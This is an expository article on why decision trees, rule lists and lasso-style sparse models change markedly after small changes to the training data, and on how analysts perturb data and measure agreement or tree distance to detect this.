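# Instability of interpretable models under small changes in training data

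## What are interpretable models, and when is one unstable?

An interpretable model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose own structure a person can read. The usual examples are small decision trees, short lists of if-then rules and linear equations with few variables. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add scoring systems and observe that simplicity is used in practice as a proxy for readability, since a model with fewer variables and interactions is easier to inspect. People use interpretable models to predict an outcome and to learn which factors go with it. Instability interferes with the second use, because when a few training cases are added or removed, the same fitting procedure often returns a model that predicts about as well as before but has different variables, thresholds or rules.

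*Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (Turney, 1995) gives an early account of the problem, from industrial work at the National Research Council of Canada that used decision trees to predict low yield in a manufacturing process. Process engineers read the trees to understand what was causing the low yield, and they often had good reason to think that the causes stayed much the same over time. Yet different batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them, even where Turney and his co-workers could demonstrate high accuracy. Turney compared the engineers to someone consulting an oracle whose answer changes completely whenever the question changes by a word or two. His account is anecdotal, with no count of trees and no accuracy figures. But the engineers' reaction was sensible, because they wanted to know what to fix, and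 a tree could forecast bad batches accurately without telling them that.

### Trees, rule lists and sparse equations

All these models start from training data, a table in which each row (a case) holds the values of several variables and a known outcome. A fitting procedure searches for a model that matches the outcomes. Because the model is chosen to fit these cases, its error on them (the training error) is usually too optimistic, so analysts prefer the test error, which is measured on cases not used in the fitting. The statistician Leo Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, illustrated the difference with twenty points scattered around a parabola. Choosing by training error alone would favor a tenth-degree polynomial, which runs close to all twenty points but wriggles between them and predicts new points badly. A straight line is smooth but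 misses the curve.

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about a case. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows a small one for the iris data. These data contain four measurements on each of 150 plants, fifty from each of three species. The tree predicts setosa if the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, versicolor if it is wider than 0.80 cm but at most 1.75 cm, and virginica if it is wider than 1.75 cm.

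The program grows this tree one split at a time. At the top, it tries every variable and every threshold halfway between neighbouring values, and scores each candidate by how mixed the two resulting groups are. A common score is the Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over all classes, where p is a class's share of the group. A group with only one species scores 0, and all 150 plants together score 3 × (1/3 × 2/3), or about 0.67. The cut at 0.80 cm separates the fifty setosa plants (impurity 0) from the other hundred, which are an even mix of two species (impurity 0.5). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.33. No candidate scores lower, so the program keeps this cut and repeats the search inside each group that is still mixed, until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it never revisits an earlier split.

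A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that fits a case decides the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The list predicts a new charge within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, else if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, else if the person has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts "no". It therefore predicts that a 22-year-old woman with two priors will be charged again and that a 19-year-old woman with one prior will not. A rule set has no order and predicts "yes" if any of its rules applies.

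A sparse linear model multiplies each of a few variables by a coefficient and adds up the results. For example, a hypothetical hospital with forty measurements per patient might end up with a risk score of 0.03 × age + 0.8 × smoker. A standard way to fit such a model is the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so drives many of them to exactly zero. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes how a lasso survival model can select a handful of prognostic factors from a very large set of measurements, such as gene-expression levels, and combine them into a score that experts can interpret.

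Analysts perturb their data and refit the model to find out what a procedure would have returned on slightly different data. They may delete a case, hold back a tenth of the records, or add noise to the outcomes. Another common method is to draw a bootstrap sample, which *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) used to imitate having many data sets when there is only one. From N cases, the analyst draws N at random with replacement, so a case may appear several times or not at all. Five cases numbered 1 to 5 might yield the sample 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, in which cases 1 and 4 are missing. The chance that a particular case is missing is (1 − 1/N) multiplied by itself N times, or about 37 per cent when N is large. A bootstrap sample therefore changes the data far more than deleting one case does, and a model that stays the same after a deletion may still change when refitted to a bootstrap sample.

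### Predictions, structure and importances

A reader can take three things from a fitted model: its predictions, its structure (which variables it uses, in what order, and with which thresholds or signs), and its feature importances, which are scores for how much the model relies on each variable. Any of these can stay the same while another changes.

Suppose a model predicts reoffending only for people who are under 25 and have more than three prior offences. One tree can split on age first and then on priors, and another can split in the opposite order. Both give every person the same prediction, but someone who treats the top split as the main factor will name age after reading one tree and criminal record after reading the other. Permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises when one variable's values are shuffled among the cases, is the same for both trees because it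 depends only on the predictions. An importance score based on the impurity each split removes can differ between them.

*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) describes a case in which variable importances also change. Two variables are perfectly collinear, such as the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Two models make identical predictions, but one gives all the importance to the first variable and the other gives it all to the second.

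A tree's predictions can also change while its questions stay the same. In a classification tree, the predicted probability at the end of a branch (a leaf) is the share of positive cases among the training cases that landed there. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, calls the variance of that share "leaf regret" and gives it as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability and n is the number of cases in the leaf. With twenty cases and a true probability of one half, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, so an unchanged tree could easily rate the same loan applicant at 40 per cent after one draw of outcomes and 60 per cent after another. Cavus separates this from "structural regret", the variance that arises because the tree itself changes. In credit-scoring data, Cavus found that structural regret was the larger part, in some data sets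 by a factor of more than fifteen.

Importances can also shift while the variables and their signs stay the same. For example, if a linear model's two coefficients go from 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.44 and 0.49, with both variables on the same scale, their ranking flips. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, refitted common methods, including the lasso and decision trees, on repeated random splits of many data sets. Feature importances were notably less stable than predictions, and more accurate methods did not have more stable importances. The study left out rule-based explanations, so it is evidence about importance scores, not the structure of trees or rules.

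Refits of a model can match on part of its structure without matching on all of it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests a model that can give each variable a small tree, which shows how the variable's effect depends on other variables. The model was refitted five times, each time on 80 per cent of the rows. All five refits matched on whether to split at all for 77 per cent of 376 variables, and on the whole tree for 71 per cent. Variables that were never split counted as matches in both figures, which keeps them close together.

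### Breiman's definition

The standard definition of instability is informal. Breiman considered procedures that produce a series of models from simple to complex, such as the best linear equation with one variable, then the best with two, and so on. He called such a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can change the series greatly. He described the definition as heuristic, set no threshold for "small" or "large", and relied on examples.

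Breiman's main contrast was between two ways of fitting a linear equation. Subset selection looks for the equation with the smallest training error that uses at most k variables. Breiman found it unstable, since changing a single case can lead to a very different equation. Ridge regression keeps all the variables and limits the overall size of their coefficients, and a slight change in the data moves its solution only slightly. *Bagging Predictors* adds that linear regression on all variables is fairly stable but becomes less so as the number of variables in the equation falls, which is a problem for anyone who wants an equation short enough to read. Breiman also classed trees as unstable, along with neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Small changes in the data can have such large effects because of how these procedures choose between close competitors.

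Breiman was interested in prediction, and by "large changes" he meant changes in the fitted function. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) accordingly describes his unstable methods as those whose predictions have high variance. On that reading, the Celsius and Fahrenheit models show no instability, but an engineer who wanted to know which gauge to watch would see a complete reversal. We therefore distinguish predictive stability, which is how little a model's predictions change when the training data are perturbed, from structural stability, which is how little its structure changes.

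Predictive stability has exact definitions. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) defines a procedure as stable at levels ε and δ if, for any training set and any new case, dropping one training case at random changes the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. Structural stability is harder to define because someone has to decide when two trees count as different. Turney avoided this problem by comparing how two trees classify artificial cases.

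On any of these definitions, instability is a property of a procedure together with a data set, so it can't be seen in a single printed tree. The top split of the iris tree is a stable example. The widest setosa petal measures 0.6 cm and the narrowest petal of the other species 1.0 cm, so deleting any one plant still leaves setosa separable from the rest. Removing the one setosa plant at 0.6 cm shifts the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.75. In contrast, the decision trees that Turney's engineers read changed from batch to batch.

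Stability also depends on more than the data set. On the COMPAS data from Florida, Angelino and colleagues ran an exact search for the best rule list ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the cases. Every result was the same as, or similar to, one of two lists, which share three rules and differ in a fourth. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) reports the opposite result on the same data. Two splits produced rule sets that performed almost identically but had no rule in common. Both rule sets use prior offences, but one sets the threshold at four and the other at ten. A reader who saw only one of them could not tell that the other existed. The two studies prepared their variables differently and searched for different kinds of model, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

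### What instability is not

Instability is closely related to overfitting. An overfitted model has a small training error and a large test error, so one model and one test set are enough to detect overfitting, whereas detecting instability requires fitting at least two models. The two problems often occur together. For example, Breiman's tenth-degree polynomial overfits because it follows the random variation in its twenty data points. But scikit-learn lists them as separate drawbacks of trees, and Turney's trees were unstable even though they predicted well, so a low test error does not show that a model is stable.

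A trained model can also be sensitive to small changes in its input at prediction time. The iris tree classifies a plant with a petal 1.74 cm wide as a versicolor and one with a petal 1.76 cm wide as a virginica, although neither the training data nor the tree has changed. The two kinds of sensitivity are easy to confuse because Vidal and Ferry, like many others, use "robustness" for resistance to changes in both the input and the training data.

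Some fitting procedures are also random. scikit-learn has an option that draws one random threshold per variable instead of trying them all, so two runs on the same data can give different trees. Even an exhaustive search may find tied splits. In the iris data, a cut on petal length at 2.45 cm isolates the same fifty setosa plants as the cut on petal width, with the same impurity, and a program that breaks ties at random can put either at the top. Breiman's *Arcing classifiers* used a wider definition of instability that includes small perturbations of a model's construction as well as of its training set. An analyst can isolate the variation caused by the procedure's own randomness by refitting on unchanged data with different random seeds.

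Finally, the model may change because the process itself has changed. A new tree from a new batch could mean that a different fault is now lowering the yield, which an engineer would want to know. Turney pointed out that a stable procedure can help detect such changes, because ordinary fluctuation between batches changes its models only slightly, so a large change indicates a shift in the process. An unstable procedure produces large changes whether or not the process has shifted. Turney gave this as the central reason for wanting stable procedures.

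## Why can a small change in the data produce a different model?

A fitting procedure scores many candidate models and keeps only the best one. If the two best scores are close, changing a few training cases can change which model is kept, and the runner-up may use entirely different variables.

### One patient and the first split

In an invented example, 20 of 40 patients are ill and 20 are healthy. Test A is positive for 16 of the ill patients and 4 of the healthy ones. Test B is positive for 15 of the ill and 3 of the healthy. A program that grows a decision tree has to put one of these tests at the top. It compares them by Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of ill patients in a group.

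Test A sorts the patients into two groups of twenty. In the positive group 80 per cent are ill and in the negative group 20 per cent, so both groups, and their average, have an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.320. Test B is positive for 18 patients, 15 of them ill, which gives an impurity of 0.278. It is negative for 22 patients, 5 of them ill, which gives 0.351. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.318. This is 0.002 lower than for A, so the program puts B at the top. The difference has no practical meaning, because a doctor who relied on either test alone would misclassify eight of the forty patients.

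If we remove one ill patient who was positive on B and negative on A, B loses a correct classification and A loses an error. A's negative group shrinks to 19 patients, 3 of them ill, and A's average impurity falls to 0.294. B's positive group shrinks to 17 patients, 14 of them ill, and B's average impurity rises to 0.325. The program now puts A at the top, by a much wider margin than B had before.

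Every split below the top one then depends on a different division of the patients. Suppose that 12 of the ill patients and one of the healthy ones test positive on both A and B. The B-positive branch of the first tree holds 18 patients and the A-positive branch of the second holds 20, but the two branches share only 13. In each branch, the next split has to separate a few healthy patients from many ill ones. There are three healthy patients in the first branch and four in the second, and only one of them is in both. If B tends to give false positives in young patients and A in patients who take a certain drug, the first tree may split next on age and the second on medication.

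Two trees that start with different tests can still sort the patients into the same four groups if each uses the other's first test in both of its branches. The trees then differ only in the order of the tests. But a greedy program chooses that test in a branch only if it scores better there than every other variable.

### How often the winner changes

We chose a convenient patient for the example. To see how often chance alone would change which split scores better, we can compare the gap between two splits with its standard error, the typical amount the gap varies from one sample to another. In the 40-patient example, the standard error is about 0.10, roughly fifty times the gap of 0.002, so the data contain almost no information about which test is better.

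The table below assumes that the observed gap is normally distributed around the true gap. It is only an illustration, because impurity scores are at best roughly normal and a real search has more than two candidates. If the truly better split scores best with probability p, two independent samples produce different winners with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Amount of data | True gap, in standard errors | Better split wins | Two fresh samples disagree |
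|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 4 times as much | 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 16 times as much | 2 | 98% | 4% |
| Any size, exact tie | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error of the estimated gap between two splits, so the same true gap becomes twice as large relative to that error. More data therefore make the choice between the splits more stable when one is truly better, though a small gap takes more data to detect. No amount of data will make the choice stable if the two splits are equally good in the population.

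Drawing a fresh sample changes the data far more than deleting a few rows, because two fresh samples have no cases in common. Under the same assumptions, deleting a random 2.5 per cent of the cases changes the winner of an exact tie only about 5 per cent of the time, and refitting to a bootstrap sample changes it 25 per cent of the time. One close pair of splits is therefore not enough to explain why whole trees change after small deletions, but a tree involves many choices, each with many candidates. With 500 cases and 40 numerical variables, a program may have to compare almost 20,000 cuts for the top split alone. Switching between neighbouring thresholds on the same variable often moves only one case to the other side of the split, so the exact threshold is especially easy to shift.

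A tree repeats only if all its splits do, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a tree has seven splits, as a full tree of depth three does, and each has a probability of 0.8 of repeating in a new sample, given that the earlier ones have repeated. The probability that all seven repeat is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 per cent. For the whole tree to repeat nine times in ten, each split would need a probability of about 98.5 per cent.

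Lower splits are usually harder to repeat than the top one because the program chooses them from fewer cases. A gap of two standard errors in the full data is only one standard error in a branch with a quarter of the cases, which raises the chance of disagreement from 4 to 27 per cent. But a changed split near the bottom affects only a small group, while a changed top split alters the groups for every later choice.

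### Many models near the minimum

This cascade occurs only in procedures that choose one split at a time. A procedure that compares whole models avoids it, but whole models can also be nearly tied. Breiman (2001) gave the best-known account of this in *Statistical Modeling*. He observed that a class of models often contains many different equations or trees with about the same minimal error, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses describe the same incident very differently.

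Breiman's main example is subset selection. An analyst who wants an equation with five of 30 variables has about 140,000 subsets to choose from. Breiman wrote that many of them generally have a training error within 1 per cent of the lowest, and that the same holds for test error. Even if only one subset in a thousand came that close, there would be about 140 rival equations.

Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration, without tying them to a data set. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. Someone who wanted to know which variables matter would get three almost entirely different answers and would have no good reason, based on the errors, to prefer one of them.

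Breiman also reported that removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of the training cases could produce a tree that was quite different from the original but had almost the same test error. He attributed this to many models having errors close to the minimum. A slight change in the data raises some of these errors and lowers others, so the procedure can select a different model, which may have a very different form.

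Many different models can predict about equally well, and training can produce a different one even when the data stays the same. In another of his experiments, Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data with three variables, varying only the random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each of which gave a different picture of the data. Changing the data slightly is therefore one of several ways to get a different model from among those that perform about equally well.

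Shortening a model can create many competing models. Breiman described how medical researchers commonly start with 15 variables in a logistic or survival model and delete the less important ones until four remain. There is only one equation with all 15 variables, but there are 1,365 ways to choose four of them. He warned that a slight change in the data would very possibly lead to a different four-variable model and a different conclusion about which variables are important.

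These are Breiman's observations as an experienced analyst, and he did not report how often the trees changed or by how much. His account also does not imply that every data set has many near-best models. For some problems, researchers have since listed all the near-best models, which together are called the Rashomon set, so they can check directly how many there are.

### Keeping, dropping and shrinking

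Crowding most affects procedures that must keep one candidate and discard the rest. In his 1996 paper on instability, Breiman compared such procedures with smoother ones in a case simple enough for exact formulas, a linear regression whose variables are uncorrelated and share a common scale. Ordinary regression gives each variable a coefficient b, which each method then modifies differently.

Subset selection keeps b unchanged if its size is at least a threshold λ and otherwise replaces it with zero. Ridge regression replaces b with b/(1 + λ), where λ now sets the strength of the shrinkage. The nonnegative garotte, one of the intermediate methods the paper covers, multiplies b by 1 − λ²/b² and sets the result to zero if that factor is negative.

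Suppose that a small change in the data moves one ordinary coefficient from 2.05 to 1.95. The three methods then give these results:

| Method | Before (b = 2.05) | After (b = 1.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Subset selection, λ = 2 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Nonnegative garotte, λ = 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

Subset selection turns a change of 0.10 into a change of 2.05 because the coefficient crosses the threshold. Ridge regression turns the same change of 0.10 into 0.05. It is more stable, but it keeps every variable, so the model loses the short list that made it readable.

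With the garotte, the coefficient barely moves, yet the variable still drops out of the equation. The lasso behaves similarly in this simple case because it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient and stops at zero. With either method, the list of variables can change while the predictions stay almost the same.

Decision trees are closer to subset selection, because at each node the algorithm applies one split in full and gives no weight to the others, even those that scored almost as well.

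These abrupt choices can also reduce accuracy. In simulations that led to the 1996 paper, Breiman found that the best equation from subset selection often predicted better than the best ridge equation. But subset selection did worse overall, because its errors varied so erratically that its best equation could not be reliably identified from the data.

### Surrogate variables

Near ties are especially common when variables are correlated. In the 40-patient example, tests A and B give the same result for 28 patients, which helps explain why they score almost equally well. Two variables are called surrogate variables when they are so strongly related that either can replace the other in a model. Once a tree has split on one, the other usually adds little and may never appear in the tree.

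*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a version of this for the lasso. In its setting, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and on an observed variable unrelated to that quantity. The hidden quantity might be academic ability, which the analyst observes only through two equally accurate test scores. The lasso starts with no variables and adds them as the analyst relaxes its penalty. Once one test score enters, it explains most of what the other could, so the unrelated variable enters next. As the sample grows, the chance that a given score enters first and the unrelated variable second approaches one half.

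The proof holds only when the measurement error in the scores shrinks as the sample grows and the hidden quantity's effect is only slightly larger than the unrelated variable's. Still, many earlier authors had noticed the same behaviour without proving it, and the result matches the last row of the first table. The two scores are equally good, so a larger sample does not make the choice between them less arbitrary.

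The agreement gets worse with more surrogates. Faletto and Bien note that if there are q equally good measurements of the hidden quantity, the lasso tends to pick each of them with probability 1/q. With ten measurements, the lasso would pick the same one in two fresh samples only about 10 per cent of the time. They give the example of genes in the same biological pathway, whose expression levels may be nearly identical apart from measurement noise. A researcher who fits one sparse model to such data will see one gene selected and no indication of the others.

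Several groups of surrogates multiply the number of equivalent models. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) discusses four variables in two pairs, where a good model needs one variable from each pair. It argues that analysts should ideally report all four such models and which variables can replace each other. Five groups of three surrogates would give 3⁵ = 243 models. This is one way Breiman's crowded minimum can arise even if the outcome depends on only five underlying quantities.

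However, a high correlation does not always make the choice unstable. Two surrogates' scores tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample, so the standard error of the gap between them shrinks along with the gap. For example, two laboratories' measurements of the same hormone will be highly correlated, but if one laboratory is slightly more accurate, enough data can still show consistently which is better. The choice stays unstable only while the gap is small compared with its standard error.

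### The sparsity theorem

These examples raise the possibility that no procedure can be both sparse and stable. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved a version of this in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, but their theorem uses a strict definition of stability and a weak definition of sparsity.

Their notion is uniform stability. A procedure has a uniform stability bound of β for training sets of n cases if deleting any one case from any such set changes the error on any new case by at most β. This is stricter than the previous section's definition of predictive stability, which dropped a random case and allowed exceptions with a small probability. Ridge regression nevertheless satisfies it with a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so with ten times as many cases the bound is about ten times smaller.

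The theorem's only sparsity requirement is that the procedure can recognise duplicate columns. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), which contains the full proof, defines this to mean that if two columns of the data are identical, at least one of the procedure's best solutions gives a nonzero coefficient to no more than one of them. The lasso and subset selection meet this condition, but ridge regression does not, because it spreads the weight over both columns.

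The proof duplicates the variables. Suppose two thermometers record deviations from a normal temperature and have agreed exactly in every case so far. The lasso finds that the outcome is 2 times the reading, and it can use either thermometer in the equation with the same error and the same penalty. Then a new case is added in which the first thermometer reads 0, the second reads 5 and the outcome is 0. The equation with the first thermometer predicts this case perfectly, while the one with the second predicts 10. The lasso can therefore keep the first equation without increasing the error or the penalty.

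If the analyst deletes that case, the two equations are tied again, and the lasso may return the second one. The prediction for a new case with readings of 0 and 5 then jumps from 0 to 10. The jump is the same size whether there are a hundred other cases or a million, because both equations fit all of them equally well. A program that always favours the first thermometer in a tie would have the same problem if the added case read 5 on the first thermometer and 0 on the second.

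The general proof does this with every variable at once. From all training sets and new cases with a true outcome of zero, it takes the pair on which the procedure makes its largest possible error, then duplicates all the columns. Deleting one case can then change the error by at least that much. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved the result for the lasso and described its stability as "as bad as it gets" in this sense.

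The theorem describes the worst case, and an analyst's data may be far from it. The proof needs variables that agree throughout the training data and then disagree sharply in one case, which in practice might lead someone to suspect a measurement error. Other researchers have therefore defined stability for the data set at hand. *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) measures how far each number in a data set would have to move before the lasso could select different variables. The selection is safe from any change smaller than this distance, but if the distance is zero, arbitrarily small changes are enough to alter it. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* likewise studies procedures that return the usual selection whenever that selection is stable on the given data. Neither approach contradicts the theorem, because a procedure can be stable on one data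 set and unstable on another.

The theorem also concerns the stability of a model's predictions, not of its structure. Switching between the two thermometers would make the structure less stable even if they agreed in all future cases. The proof assumes a procedure that gives each variable a coefficient, so it does not directly cover decision trees and rule lists. Trees are unstable for the reasons already described, which do not depend on the theorem.

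Another way around the result is to add randomness. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) presents a version of the lasso that adds noise at each step of the fitting, and proves that it is stable in a probabilistic sense. The guarantee also covers the list of variables with nonzero coefficients. However, the noise makes the fit somewhat worse, and because the guarantee is probabilistic, two runs on the same data can still return different lists. Averaging equations fitted to many subsamples can also restore stability, but the average usually contains more variables than any single equation. Xu left open whether other useful notions of stability avoid the conflict with sparsity.

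*ControlBurn* (2021) introduces a method for choosing a few variables to use in a collection of trees. It acknowledges that the method's choice among highly correlated variables can change after an arbitrarily small perturbation, and that the data set may have to be very large for a model to be both sparse and stable. This is consistent with the first table, where sixteen times as much data reduced disagreement from 43 to 4 per cent, though the extra data helped only because one split really was better than the other.

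## How is instability detected and measured?

To test whether a model is unstable, analysts perturb the training data, refit the model with the same settings, and compare the result with the original. They typically repeat this fifty to several hundred times, because removing one group of patients may leave a tree unchanged while removing another changes it completely. They then average the similarity over pairs of models. This average depends heavily on how they perturb the data and what they count as similar.

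### Ways of perturbing the data

Leaving out one case at a time is the smallest perturbation. It shows whether the model depends on a single record, and it matches the theoretical definitions of stability that are based on deleting one case. Adding a case serves the same purpose. Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, fitted a tree to 106 cases from a medical data set on the lymphatic system, added one randomly chosen case, and got a tree with nearly twice as many questions.

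Deleting a few per cent of the cases and refitting the model shows whether it would stay much the same if data went missing in an ordinary way, such as when a file is lost or a clinic fails to report. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, left out a tenth of the cases each time. They divided the data into ten parts and fitted ten models, each without a different part. They did this for five different divisions and compared all 50 models.

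Bootstrap samples imitate a new draw from the same population. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, preferred them to noise and subsampling because they wanted to measure variation due to sampling, and because statisticians understand the bootstrap well. But three copies of one patient in a bootstrap sample count as three separate patients with identical data, and they can bring a leaf up to the minimum size. Subsampling without replacement avoids this duplication. *Stability Assessment for Tree Learners*, the documentation of a function in the R package stablelearner, gives the default subsample size as 63.2 per cent of the cases, about the share of distinct cases in a large bootstrap sample.

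Turney split the data at random into two halves and fitted a model to each. The halves share no cases, so they are close to two independent batches. But because each model is fitted to only half the data, the result probably understates the stability of a model fitted to all the cases.

Adding noise alters the recorded values but keeps every case. It shows whether the model relies on measurements being more precise than they are, so the noise should be about as large as the measurement error. Gan and colleagues added noise to test methods that group similar cases or compress many variables into a few, but they used random splits to test the feature importances of predictive models.

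Finally, an analyst can wait for new data. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) describe a hospital that fits a tree to a small data set and refits it after more patients arrive. A doctor who has used the first tree may not trust the second if it looks very different. For the initial data set, Bertsimas and Digalakis drew a random half of the data they already had, so a change in the population could not explain a difference between the trees.

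The table compares these perturbations. The third column gives the probability, from the earlier calculation, that two refits choose different splits when two candidate splits are exactly tied.

| Perturbation | Original cases that both fits use | Fits disagree on an exact tie | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out (500 cases) | All but two | 2% | Dependence on a single record |
| Leave out a different tenth | 80% | 15% | Small losses of data |
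| Half the data, then all of it | 50% | 25% | Whether an update preserves the model |
| Subsample of 63.2% | About 40% | 28% | Resampling without repeated cases |
| Bootstrap sample | About 40% | 33% | A new draw from the same population |
| Two separate halves | None | 50% | Two independent, smaller batches |
| Added noise | All, with altered values | Depends on the noise | Measurement error |

The choice between the two splits is equally arbitrary in every row. Yet it looks almost perfectly stable when the analyst leaves out one case at a time, and no more consistent than chance when the analyst compares halves of the data. A stability score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the perturbation, and scores from studies that used different perturbations are not comparable.

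### Agreement between predictions

Turney measures the predictive stability of a procedure as the expected agreement between the models it fits to two independent samples. Agreement is the probability that the two models assign a randomly drawn input to the same class.

Turney's algorithm estimates stability by splitting the data into random halves, fitting a model to each half, and testing each model's accuracy on the other half. It then generates many artificial cases and records how often the two models classify them the same way. It repeats this with new splits and averages both the accuracy and the agreement. With 10,000 artificial cases, the standard error of the agreement between two given models is at most half a percentage point. The number of splits limits precision more. With 100 splits, the standard error of the average agreement could reach five percentage points, and each additional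 split requires fitting two more models.

Turney recommended generating the artificial cases by drawing every variable uniformly and independently, even though real variables are correlated. Suppose two thermometers with a scale from 0 to 100 have always given the same reading. One tree predicts a fault if the first thermometer reads above 50, and another does so if the second reads above 50. The trees always agree on real cases but agree on only half of the uniformly drawn cases, which shows that they use different thermometers.

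Turney explained the reasoning with the story of a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped. The definition fitted everyone the philosopher had met, but it also fitted a plucked chicken that a pupil brought in. Like the chicken, uniform inputs separate properties that always occur together in the data.

Many artificial cases, however, are impossible or extremely rare. If one thermometer reads 5 and the other 95, a maintenance worker will suspect that one is broken, and the trees' predictions hardly matter. Dwyer and Holte adopted Turney's measure but tested their trees on real cases they had set aside. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Region compatibility based stability assessment for decision trees*, also used real cases. Testing on real cases shows whether predictions change for cases like those in the data, while testing on Turney's artificial cases shows whether the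 underlying rule has changed. Both measures are called agreement, but for the two thermometer trees the result is 100 per cent on real cases and 50 per cent on artificial ones.

High agreement can also arise by chance. If two models each predict a rare disease for 5 per cent of patients, chosen at random, they agree on about 90 per cent of patients, because both usually predict "healthy". Turney pointed out that a procedure that ignores the data and always returns the same answer is perfectly stable. This is a good reason to report accuracy alongside stability, as his algorithm does.

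### Distances between trees

Turney had two main objections to comparing models by structure. A structural measure made for trees can't be used to compare a tree with a neural network, and it may count logically equivalent trees as different. Guidotti and Ruggieri argue, however, that measures of interpretability have to deal with the written form of a model, since that is what people see.

Many structural measures cover only part of that form. Some compare only the size or depth of two trees. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) review several others in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*. One compares only which variables the trees use, so any two trees with the same variables have a distance of zero, whatever their thresholds. Another compares the variables node by node. It also ignores thresholds, and it counts two trees as different if they apply the same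 tests in a different order. Dwyer and Holte criticise two older measures that give the lowest possible score whenever the top splits differ, even if the trees are nearly identical below.

Bertsimas and Digalakis designed a distance that includes thresholds and ignores the order of the questions along a path. It treats a tree as a collection of paths from the top to a leaf. Each path has a lower and an upper limit for every numerical variable, a set of permitted categories for every categorical variable, and a predicted class. If a path never tests a numerical variable, the limits are the ends of that variable's range.

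For numerical variables, the distance between paths p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ (|uₚ − u_q| + |lₚ − l_q|) / (2 × range) + λ if the classes differ.

Here u and l are the upper and lower limits, and the sum runs over all variables. Categorical variables add a similar term for the categories that only one of the paths permits. The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for predicting different classes. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest λ = 2D for trees of depth D, which gives the ranges and the classes equal weight.

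To compare two trees, the program pairs their paths to minimize the total distance, a standard matching problem that computers solve exactly and quickly. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path adds a weight to the total. To get this weight, the program takes the fraction of the range that the path covers for each variable it restricts, and adds these fractions. For example, a leftover path for ages 50 to 100 and blood pressures 0 to 50, both on scales from 0 to 100, would add 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The program then divides the total by 2^D(2D + λ), an upper bound on the distance between two trees of depth D.

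For example, suppose that two trees each have a single split, all variables range from 0 to 100, λ is 2, and both trees predict "healthy" below the cut and "ill" above it. The upper bound is then 2 × (2 + 2) = 8.

If one tree splits age at 50 and the other at 60, the program pairs the two "healthy" paths and the two "ill" paths. In each pair, one limit differs by 10, which adds 10/200 = 0.05. The total is 0.10, or 1.25 per cent of the maximum.

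If one tree splits age at 50 and the other splits blood pressure at 50, their "healthy" paths differ in two limits. The first path stops at age 50 and the second at age 100, while for blood pressure the first stops at 100 and the second at 50. Each difference adds 50/200 = 0.25, so the "healthy" paths contribute 0.5. The "ill" paths contribute another 0.5, which brings the total to 1, or 12.5 per cent of the maximum.

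The difference of 12.5 per cent is the largest that two trees of this kind can reach, though it looks small for trees that have nothing in common except their predicted classes. The upper bound assumes that all paired paths predict different classes, which never happens here because the program can always pair "ill" with "ill". The percentage also depends on the depth limit. With a limit of four and λ = 8, the bound would be 256 and the same two trees would differ by only 0.4 per cent. Bertsimas and Digalakis acknowledge that their bound is conservative and that a generous depth limit lowers the percentages.

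Their example from patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, gives a better sense of the scale. A tree fitted to half of the data had four levels and used five variables, while one fitted to all the data had two levels and used two variables. The distance between them was 11.21 per cent. Another pair of trees differed only in one threshold, by about 7 per cent of that variable's range, and the distance between them was 0.18 per cent.

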